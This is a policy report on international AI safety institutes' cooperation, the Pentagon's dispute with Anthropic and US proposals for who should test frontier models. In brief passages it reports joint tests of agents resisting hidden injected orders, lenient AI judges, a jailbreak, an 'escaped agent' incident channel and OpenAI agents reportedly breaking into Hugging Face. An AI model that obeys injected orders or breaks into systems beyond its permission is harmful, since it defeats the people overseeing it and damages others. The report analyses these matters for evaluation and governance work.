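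The institutes said they were more interested in methods than in scores, and their findings about methods are more useful. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. A government that relied on automatic scoring would often have reported that an agent was safer than human reviewers judged it to be.

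A pass can also mean different things in different languages. The Canadian team found that agents resisted hidden orders better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French team warned that a single pass rate is very hard to interpret when agents pass some tasks by refusing and others by completing them. Even the English figures for the stronger model differ slightly between the report's Canadian chapter (57 per cent) and its French chapter (60 per cent), perhaps because the teams counted the tasks differently.

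In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two openly available models on two public sets of problems. They began with the same settings, then each changed different ones. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But one model became less accurate when testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other was largely unaffected. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed. Two laboratories could therefore publish different hacking scores for the same model because of one setting or a faulty simulated computer.

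These exercises are weaker evidence that ten countries could each reach the same result alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the third, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain this division of work. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi judgments.

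The tests also avoided the hardest problem for governments. They used mostly public tasks, so nobody had to share a secret, and the report labels the models only A to F, so a ministry reading the results could not tell which product had failed.

### The first shared guide

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. Under the guide, evaluators should decide what to measure before they start and score every model's answers by the same rules. But they need not always give each model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. To find the most a model can do, they have to look for the prompts and settings that suit it best.

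The guide builds on a NIST document, so American methods have reached nine other members through voluntary agreement. The guide also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible, so a developer could use the same methods to help meet European rules. This is a modest success for cooperation between bodies with very different powers.

The members' guide leaves out most of the tests that matter to security agencies: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not explain how to interpret results. UK AISI's simulated network attacks test agents, so the guide does not cover them, although many of its practices would still apply. UK AISI said in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members would turn to agents next.

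### What security stops them sharing

After San Diego, the members agreed that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They listed what to share and what to withhold as an open question.

The Canadian institute argued for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in July 2026, but it divided readers into three groups. The public would learn how testers built a dangerous dataset but would not see its contents. Trusted bodies could receive more under suitable controls, and developers might need every detail to fix their models. The institute gave the Network's members as an example of bodies that could securely receive methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

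Others would draw a tighter circle. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted information into three tiers, according to whether it belongs to a company and how much harm a leak could do:

- Institutes should share general testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident and lessons about running an institute with the whole Network.
- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods, risk forecasts, and results for models that companies have already released.
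- They should normally keep results for unreleased models, access to those models, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies out of the Network, but might share them with particular allies.

She is cautious about sharing methods because a tester's techniques for drawing out a model's full ability could help a criminal do the same. Leaked results could also show a rival which lines of research are promising. A company that fears for its secrets may stop cooperating with an institute that cannot compel it. She adds that if every institute adopts the same methods, they will all make the same mistakes and nobody will be able to notice.

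*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. The best known group of such countries is the Five Eyes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four of the five belong to the Network. The other six members, including Kenya and the EU's AI Office, do not have the same standing intelligence arrangements with the United States.

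A smaller group of governments can share more because its members have cleared staff, secure systems and long experience of trusting one another with secrets. But an agency that receives a secret usually needs the supplying country's permission to pass it on, so a British intelligence officer might learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell a British hospital. The Network's members can publish almost everything they share, but they share little sensitive information.

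#### After a classified test

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased American model on a secret copy of a power company's network. The model takes control in four of ten attempts, each time through an unknown flaw in login software that Japanese companies also use. The US centre learns of the result and wants to help Japan's institute, and it has four options.

| What it passes on | What Japan could do with it | Why officials might refuse |
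|---|---|---|
| A score: four out of ten | Very little, without knowing how well defended the network was | The developer expects confidentiality, and a rival would learn which model to steal |
| The method: the network's design, the number of attempts and the prompts that worked | Build a similar test and compare results | The details could guide an attacker and reveal the flaw |
| A warning: fix or disconnect this login software | Protect its companies before the model's release | The NSA may want to keep using the flaw |
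| Nothing | Find out after the release, possibly from an attack | Withholding the result is the easiest way to protect the secret |

The warning protects the most people and can be shared without the score. Japan would have to accept it without proof, much as the public had to accept the unexplained changes to DES, but it would lose little by installing a fix if the warning turned out to be mistaken.

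Japan would need the test method, not just a warning, for the two countries to agree on how capable a model may be. The centre could remove the secret flaw and share the rest of the method: how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how active the defenders were. Japan could then build its own network with different flaws. The two scores would not match exactly, but officials would be discussing the same kind of test.

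The answer also depends on timing. Once the software's maker has distributed a fix and the model is on sale, most of the reasons for secrecy are gone. Under Thurnherr's scheme, the result would then move from the tier for close allies to the tier for case-by-case decisions. The civilian centre would still need the NSA's agreement, because it cannot declassify another agency's findings.

### Conflicts that have happened, and predicted ones

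The best documented conflict between security and cooperation is the reported American request in September 2026 that developers withhold new models from UK AISI, the Network's coordinator. The request was made on security grounds and reversed within weeks, but it threatened the coordinator's work. The two countries have one of the closest intelligence relationships in the world, so joining a smaller and more trusted group does not guarantee access.

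The classified American cyber threshold is also a documented obstacle, but whether it has blocked a particular agreement yet is less certain. Security was also part of Britain's reason for refusing to sign in Paris, but ministers complained that the declaration covered security too briefly, not that its promises would endanger the country.

Other events are consistent with conflict but do not prove it. The United States did not take part in the third joint test, yet its representatives attended the directors' meeting that same month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It may have missed the test because a new administration had other priorities or too few staff.

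The warnings about leaks and about companies ending their cooperation are plausible predictions, but there is some evidence against the second. UK AISI published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. A government, not the companies, later interrupted its testing, and by October it was testing their latest models again.

### Fort's three models and the place of China

In 2024, Fort scored three groupings of countries through which institutes could help write international standards. She thought all three could operate at once.

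The first group Fort described was made up of like-minded states, the signatories of the Seoul Declaration. The Network has nearly the same membership, but it includes Kenya, and Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. It took 20 months to complete its first guide, which is fast by ISO's standards but slow compared with the development of the models it tests. It has not agreed on the common safety thresholds that Fort assigned to this group. Adan, Guest and Araujo had argued that the Network should not decide the acceptable level of risk because that is a question of values, and the members have in effect followed that advice. Fort had warned that most institutes would need wider mandates to set standards, but the American and British governments narrowed the range of risks their institutes cover.

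Her second model added China, either alongside the Seoul signatories or in direct talks with the United States. She rated it high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy, because two powers meeting in private would leave out most of the world. She thought it suited rules about process, such as incident response plans, which can build trust without requiring shared values.

When Fort wrote, China had no formal safety institute, but she named two organisations that did similar work, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, so a foreign institute looking for a partner would still need to find out which member runs the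 tests.

China has not joined the Network. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers, who could join some working groups without a vote or full access to information. But in July 2026 the Network still had only its ten original members. Adding a Chinese body would be hard while the American member says it takes part to counter authoritarian influence. China's absence has practical disadvantages. CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 days before its planned release, but a Chinese tester working with them might have raised the same concerns with the company earlier.

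The third model relied on inclusive bodies such as the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, which had 39 participating countries in 2024. Institutes would only advise their national delegations. Events at the UN support Fort's doubts about the speed and expertise of such bodies. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in 2026, officials kept returning to the lack of a dependable way to evaluate AI systems, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026). The UN's scientific panel found no solid framework for evaluating several agents working together. A wide membership helped to identify these gaps, but the few institutes with the staff and computers will probably have to fill them. Inclusive bodies can also reject a security agency's proposals, a strength that Fort's ratings do not fully capture. ISO refused the NSA's ciphers when delegates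 found the agency's reasons inadequate.

Fort's second model has changed the most since 2024, though diplomats, not the institutes, led the change. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Incidents are close to the subject Fort had recommended for the two countries. One reason to start there is that a government can warn a rival about an escaped agent without revealing how it tests its models or how capable it allows them to be.

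## The Pentagon and Anthropic: when a defence ministry is the customer

A defence ministry that buys AI models usually wants as few limits on their use as possible. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic disagreed over two such limits. The department excluded the company as a "supply chain risk", and two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws.

### The contract and its two limits

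US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

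Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The company would have learned of an officer breaking the policy only if somebody had reported it.

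### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

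Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allowed surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An analyst could, for example, ask a model to combine scattered records into a profile of every person in a city, which would once have needed far too many staff. Amodei also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

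The department mainly objected to a supplier having control over its operations. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" through its contract terms. According to him, its leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander would hardly have time to call a company during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

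Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more general case for the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. A democratic argument also supports this view, since voters can remove the politicians who make the law but not Amodei.

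That argument justifies buying from someone else, but it doesn't show that a supplier with unwelcome terms is dangerous. Hegseth nevertheless gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably.

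### What the designation did

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the defence department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no law authorised this ban on commercial activity.

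Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March was narrower and relied on two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers from sensitive information systems. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the label is traditionally associated with foreign adversaries.

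The designation applies to contractors through their contracts, which prohibit excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". It does not stop the public or other companies from using Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it is unclear whether the prohibition covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the contract. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic entirely, which would give the ban much of the broader effect that Hegseth had no power to impose.

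### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because it had to challenge the two laws in different courts. The laws look alike but define supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
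| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

#### The California ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert attacks by hostile parties, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

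The department's own records weakened its case because they contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 27 February. The written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no technical means of doing so, the government argued instead that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it.

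This second fear is more plausible, because a developer decides what a model learns to refuse. But the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. Lin found nothing in the department's records to explain why the tests would miss such a change. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust.

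#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the department. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

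In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He held that, under this law, a company "manipulates" a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The two judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it would not do work the department considered authorised and necessary.

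Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

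Under the majority's broad reading, every leading developer manipulates its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review adds that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk. The department would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's findings on both points.

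The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, and the two readings of the statutes can both be right. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Both courts knew that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company aired its views in public. The majority concluded from this that the contract, not the criticism, had caused the break. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from an email that Michael sent on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close". She thought the department would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. Whichever law applies, the email is hard to explain if the department really feared sabotage.

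On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the two judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

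The petition was undecided in late November, and the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The Washington ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### Three standards for one model

The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because they applied different standards to the same model, for example one that can write software, interpret video and steer a drone.

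One standard concerns danger in public hands, such as help with hacking, which is what AI safety institutes mainly test for.

Another test would check whether the model is reliable in military use, for example whether it can tell an ambulance from an army lorry through smoke, or when an enemy has disguised the lorry.

The last is about which military uses are acceptable. Someone has to decide whether the drone may fire at the lorry without a person's approval. Testing can inform that decision but can't settle it, because people may reject a use even when the model performs it perfectly.

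Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the models were not reliable enough, so a better model could weaken his case. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it an unacceptable use, and a better model would strengthen that objection by letting the government watch more people more closely. When the department demanded "all lawful uses", it was also taking the position that the law should decide which uses are acceptable and a supplier should not add its own restrictions.

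In making the designation, Hegseth judged whether the department could trust the supplier. He did not apply any of these standards to Claude. A buyer may properly investigate a supplier's trustworthiness, but a foreign government should not read the designation as evidence that Claude is dangerous or unreliable.

### The buyer as judge

A defence ministry has advantages in judging how dangerous and reliable a model is. Its hackers and weapons scientists know what help an attacker would need. It can also test a model on realistic tasks that outsiders never see. The US department tested Claude with prompts that imitated real work and compared the model's answers with those of people. A civilian tester would struggle to judge how good those answers need to be.

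A defence ministry that both buys and assesses a model has reasons to assess it inaccurately, since it may want the abilities it is assessing as dangers. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had called the company an unacceptable threat. In June the NSA's director gained a say over which models count as dangerously good at hacking. An agency in that position might play down a danger to keep a useful model available, or exaggerate it to get early access.

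A ministry that buys AI also negotiates with the supplier, and it can use an unfavourable risk assessment to put pressure on that supplier. The department's regulations required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before any designation under section 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025 and had the necessary expertise. He may well have been the best informed official on the subject, but he also had the most to gain if Anthropic gave in, and an outsider reading his memorandum can't tell how much of it reflects his knowledge of the model and how much reflects his frustration with the talks.

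Defenders of the department can reply that users know operational needs best. An army that approves an unreliable model endangers its own soldiers, so it has reason to be careful. It also knows how well people do the same work without the model. A model that misreads one video in fifty may alarm a civilian engineer but could still be better than an exhausted analyst. A tester who has never planned an operation may demand safeguards that make a system too slow to be useful.

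This reply is persuasive when the model's mistakes harm its user. If a navigation model sends a convoy the wrong way, the army has every reason to find out why. The reply is much weaker when the mistakes harm other people, such as a family in a misidentified vehicle or a citizen wrongly flagged by a surveillance system. They take no part in the purchase, and an official under orders to adopt AI quickly may give their losses too little weight. Both of Anthropic's limits concerned such people.

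The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may also have affected CAISI, the government's civilian centre for testing the public safety of models. Unnamed officials reportedly linked the removal of CAISI's new director in April 2026 to the dispute. If the report is right, a disagreement over military purchasing helped decide who ran CAISI, which was not a party to the contract. Because its sources are anonymous, the report is much weaker evidence than the emails and memoranda in the court record.

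### What international texts ask of armies

Governments have tried to agree on which military uses of AI are acceptable, but these efforts have mostly concerned weapons. Domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused to allow, falls mainly under national law and human rights treaties.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should keep military AI within international law and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. Their armed forces should also give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it for them throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's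 limit on them went further.

A contract for "all lawful uses" of a general-purpose model fits awkwardly with the request for well-defined uses. The department could still comply by defining and testing each use before it deploys the model. But it would have to do all of that work itself, because the contract would no longer exclude any lawful use.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar, non-binding texts. The United States and China supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China declined. The document calls on states to keep humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, maintain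 clear chains of command, assess risks and test their systems thoroughly. The US refusal came about three weeks before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic.

A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Under the group's drafts, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the others so that people keep enough judgment and control over them. The drafts would bind nobody unless states turned them into a new agreement, which a single government can block because the group works by consensus.

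The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus to pass a resolution. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, to be held in New York and open to all UN members. Its resolutions on the subject show how widely governments share the concern, but they aren't legally binding.

These texts give AI safety institutes no role and leave testing to the states that develop or use the weapons, in practice to their armed forces. So if the US defence department declares an AI weapon reliable, another government has no agreed international procedure for having a civilian institute check the claim.

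## Who should hold the standard: the arguments

The dispute is about commercial models that hospitals and students use but that could also help someone break into a power company. Few people argue that a civilian institute should decide whether a weapon works. In the United States, where an intelligence agency has gained most control, politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed four arrangements. A civilian institute could hold the standard, a defence or intelligence agency could hold it, the two could divide the work by subject or by task, or an independent assessor could test the models while the government decides how to respond to the results. Most proposals mix these arrangements, and hardly anyone would give all four parts of a standard to a single body.

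### A civilian institute

A civilian institute can publish its methods, so outsiders can find its mistakes. Developers may be more willing to give an unreleased model to scientists than to an agency that breaks into computers. Foreign institutes can work openly with a civilian institute, which can also study harms that an army has little reason to investigate, such as discrimination.

Several proposals would give NIST or its centre most of the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked the government to assign them the test methods, benchmarks and formats for disclosing results. Developers would have to complete the tests and be approved before they could win federal contracts, which would give the tests some force without a new law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed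 in October that NIST write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

OpenAI also wants a stronger civilian centre. The day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the company published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes making CAISI the federal government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI. According to a summary relayed by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI's evaluation would be mandatory for the most capable models. OpenAI argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could match the expertise, resources and access that federal testers would have.

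OpenAI has an obvious interest in this. It already has a testing agreement with the centre, and a single national regime would spare it from following different rules in each state. Lehane (2026) set out the company's wider position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when Congress was already considering new rules. He wanted mandatory requirements for the few laboratories with the most capable models, and supported state laws until Congress acts. A mandatory test would also take OpenAI time and money, so its interests are mixed. But when a company helps choose who tests its models, someone else should decide what the tester can demand.

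On 13 October, Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They asked for NIST and CAISSI to develop standards faster and for the administration to give CAISSI enough money and technical experts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Under their proposal, CAISSI, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories would test models for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers adding capacity.

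Both senators have institutional interests. Cantwell's committee oversees NIST, and one of the national laboratories is in her state. Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, so his signature shows that some people who work closely with the military also want NIST to write the standards.

### Putting the US centre into law

No statute establishes the centre, which is why a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its mission in a day. Two bills would change that. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in February, would establish a centre at NIST to help develop voluntary practices and work with foreign counterparts on compatible testing standards.

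The House bill, H.R. 9363, has advanced further. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let a centre at NIST run classified or unclassified tests with developers that volunteer. Within 180 days, the centre would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, including the capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It would write the definition with the Director of National Intelligence, the head of CISA and the White House science office. It could also share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

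These provisions would do more to stop a minister from abolishing the centre than from silencing it. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose the director. The government could not use a company's information to regulate it, or publish that information without the company's consent. These limits should help developers trust the centre, but they could also keep a bad result from the public. The centre would have no regulatory power, and the section creating it would expire after five years.

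The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the committee text's limit of 15 experts hired under special pay rules.

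Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that neither this bill nor others from the same package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced, and Cantwell could then chair the committee that handles the Senate version.

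### A defence or intelligence agency

An NSA analyst who has spent years watching foreign hackers knows which steps of an attack they find difficult, and so which model abilities would help them most. The agency has cleared staff and secure computers, and it can warn the people who defend military networks without checking whether they are allowed to hear the warning. A civilian institute would need years to build all this, while models improve within months.

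The clearest proposal along these lines is the American AI Security Act, which Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether a model has serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

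Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, the NSA would test and largely decide, but the civilian Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the defence department and the NSA. Its deadline for answering developers is an improvement on Executive Order 14409, which sets none.

Security agencies' authority is a weaker argument for letting them hold the standard than their knowledge, because an agency's powers come from law. The EU's AI Office is civilian and can take a model off the market, while the NSA cannot currently block a release. The most forceful US intervention came from a civilian department. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so within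 hours it had to switch off both models for everyone.

Five Democratic senators described this episode in a letter published in August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak, and lifted the last restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. The senators feared that allies would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They wanted a public statute to set the rules and let companies submit technical evidence and appeal. The episode is also evidence against the idea that civilian control guarantees openness, since the Commerce Department is the civilian agency that houses NIST.

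### Dividing the work

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wanted both the NSA's secret knowledge and CAISI's published research. In June he asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He called the NSA's expertise critical but argued that open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims, and his case rests more on American competitiveness than on public accountability.

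One way to divide the work is by subject. The Department of Energy already leads on nuclear risk, and Cantwell has said that the national laboratories and experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security should lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. This matches each risk with the people who understand it. But a model can combine abilities, for example by hacking into a laboratory and then helping to misuse its equipment, and separate testers could each judge the ability they tested to be tolerable.

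The work can also be divided by task, with civilian scientists writing the method and an intelligence agency supplying the secret questions. This resembles NIST's old relationship with the NSA and carries the same risk that the intelligence agency ends up making the decisions. To avoid this, the civilian staff need to see the questions and be able to reject them. They also need a right to the results, as they had under Biden's 30-day rule.

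### An independent assessor

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed separating the tester from the agency that decides. The defence department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts, to do the testing. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

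Cleared officials would still make the final decision. This follows the model of FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services after an assessor has examined them. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the plan, accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities.

Those contracts are also the plan's main weakness. The centres would be independent of developers, but they would be checking a decision by the NSA under contracts from the NSA's own parent department. A centre that regularly disagreed with the agency might worry about its next contract. Letting NIST appoint some of the assessors would reduce the problem. The Federation has no model to sell and would not do the testing, though the centres it names would gain work.

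Under the second part of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rival could object if a bank with no clear defensive need received the model first. The criteria would reveal nothing about hacking methods.

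Other supporters of outside testing favour private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would require review by "independent verification organizations". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked senators to make independent audits mandatory. They also insisted that the government set the standards, not the companies. These are campaigning groups, and several exist to press for stricter AI rules. Gottheimer's objection about clearances has some force against private auditors, but little against the research centres in the Federation's plan.

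### Clearances, publication and money

Staff at civilian bodies can obtain security clearances. The Department of Energy is civilian and holds nuclear weapons secrets, and CAISI's agreements with developers support work in classified environments. H.R. 9363 would put CAISI's power to run classified tests into law. But a clearance only makes a person eligible to see a secret. The NSA would still decide whether to share what it knows, so a law that gave testers clearances without a right to the relevant information might change little.

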